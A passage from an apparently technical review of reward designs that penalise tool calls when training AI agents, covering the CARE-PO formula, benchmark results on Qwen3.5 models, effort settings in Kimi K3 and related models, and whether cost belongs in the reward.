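where u is the number of calls divided by the reference budget, and g sets how steeply the score falls as u rises. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so a success always scores between 0.5 and 1.5. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice, and missing evidence adds up to 1 to u. A failed run earns partial credit for the evidence it found, multiplied by the same efficiency factor, but never more than 0.45. No failure can therefore score higher than a success.

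Subtracting a fixed amount per call doesn't guarantee this. The table compares the two methods, with g = 1, for a task with a reference budget of four. The correct runs that made calls found all the evidence and repeated nothing.

| Result | CARE-PO | Success minus 0.05 per call |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no calls | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct after 2 calls | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| Correct after 4 calls | 1.00 | 0.80 |
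| Correct after 20 calls | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Wrong with no calls | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With subtraction, a correct answer after 20 calls scores no more than an immediate wrong guess, and it would score less if the penalty per call were any higher. Subtraction also favours a lucky guess over an answer backed by two calls, while CARE-PO favours the backed answer.

The prompt can also set the effort to low or high. Low effort uses g = 1.5 and high effort about 0.67, so an extra call lowers the score 2.25 times as much at low effort. When an agent has just used its reference budget, one more call lowers the score of a successful run by roughly 0.5g divided by that budget. With a budget of ten, this is 0.075 at low effort and 0.033 at high effort. If failures earned nothing, the final check in the first example would be worthwhile only at high effort. The training tasks had budgets of only three to five,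 so even at high effort an extra call would lower the score by about 0.07 to 0.11, which would discourage that check.

Each group of eight training attempts also includes the recorded successful run. Training ignores this run when it scores below the group's average, as it usually does. When most attempts fail, the run scores above the average, and training on it makes the agent more likely to make calls again.

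Ye and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 and tested them three times on 165 GAIA questions. Each entry gives the success rate and the average number of calls.

| Parameters | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 | 28.1%, 4.1 | 31.9%, 5.0 | 31.9%, 7.6 |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 | 40.6%, 5.0 | 39.8%, 3.4 | 43.8%, 4.4 |
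| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 | 52.1%, 5.6 | 57.4%, 5.2 | 54.7%, 6.1 |

In five of six cases, CARE-PO raised the success rate and reduced calls. In the other, it cut calls by 59% with almost the same success rate. The high-effort setting led to more calls at every model size, but to more successes only in the 9-billion-parameter model.

Stating a call budget in the prompt worked much worse. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it lowered success to 35.4% and slightly raised the number of calls.

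More than half of the 9-billion-parameter model's saving at low effort came from runs that had previously hit the cap of 20 calls, and almost all of those runs had failed. The share of runs that hit the cap fell from 15.6% to 1.4%. But the judge rated about a fifth of the calls that training removed as necessary.

That loss shows on four other question sets, where most questions need only two facts. The 9-billion-parameter model's success rate dropped on all four. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. The other two model sizes had no significant losses. Adjusting the penalty on calls to each task in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will recognise which calls a new kind of task needs.

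OTC-PO had a more serious problem in the largest model. After 300 training steps, the agent almost stopped calling tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt, so the table shows the agent from earlier in training. The same problem appeared in a longer training run, while CARE-PO settled at about three calls. The two smaller models did not have this problem. Ye and colleagues used their own version of OTC-PO, which its inventors had tested only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

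### Effort levels in Kimi K3

Large commercial models also offer effort settings, though these mostly control how much text the model writes. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, describes reinforcement learning at several effort levels on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, Moonshot AI trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three task types and three effort levels, and then distilled them by training a single model to reproduce what the teachers would write.

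The levels can set limits instead of prices. For example, the rule that Lamb and colleagues took from K3's training subtracts a point from any run that exceeds its budget. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka describes a clearer use of prices in Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab. Its training states an effort level in the prompt and adjusts the price of each token to match. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that combines the two. Tokens carry no penalty up to a budget set by the effort level, and unnecessary tokens beyond it are penalised.

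On 210 data-analysis tasks in *Argo-Bench* (2026), K3 scored 12.5 at low effort, 22.6 at high and 28.4 at the maximum. But these effort levels don't set a budget for tool calls. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared the default and high settings of a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 28 tasks that required the agent to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it. At the high setting, it wrote 26% more text but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, and its pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. Moonshot AI's *use thinking effort* gives the maximum as the default, so "high" may have been the lower of the two settings. Either way, text and calls moved in opposite directions, so a developer who pays for calls would have to measure them separately.

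### Should the reward include cost at all?

The case for leaving the number of calls out of the reward is that success is scarce, especially early in training, and a developer can add a cap later. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of fifty needs to learn what made that attempt work, and a reward for fewer calls can outweigh that lesson by favoring the shortest of the 49 failures. Wang and colleagues saw this when they added the two scores, and the collapse of OTC-PO in the 27-billion-parameter model shows that multiplying them may not be enough to stop an agent from giving up its tools. A cap is also easier to change. If searches become cheaper, the developer can raise the cap in a minute, whereas changing the reward may require more training.

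The argument for counting calls in the reward is that agents trained on success alone don't learn to adapt to a cap, as Lamb and colleagues found, and can even get worse under a tight one, as in the programming test described earlier. Search-R1 was also tested with a cap added after training. With a limit of four searches on HotpotQA, it answered 36.5% of questions correctly, compared with 38.6% for AnySearch.

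These comparisons support training with limits more clearly than they support rewarding fewer calls, since AnySearch used both. Its test with and without the bonus does isolate the effect of the reward, which improved accuracy by 2.7 points, but the test covered only one small model and one set of questions. CARE-PO's results don't show whether rewarding fewer calls helps, because Ye and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one trained on success alone.

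If an agent only has to respect a limit, rewarding success within that limit is simpler than penalising each call, and the developer has no penalty size to choose. A per-call penalty makes more sense when every call costs money and most tasks need far fewer calls than the cap allows. The evidence favours applying the penalty only to successful runs and keeping it small until the agent can solve the task fairly often. The developer still needs the cap, since some of CARE-PO's runs used all 20 calls even at low effort.
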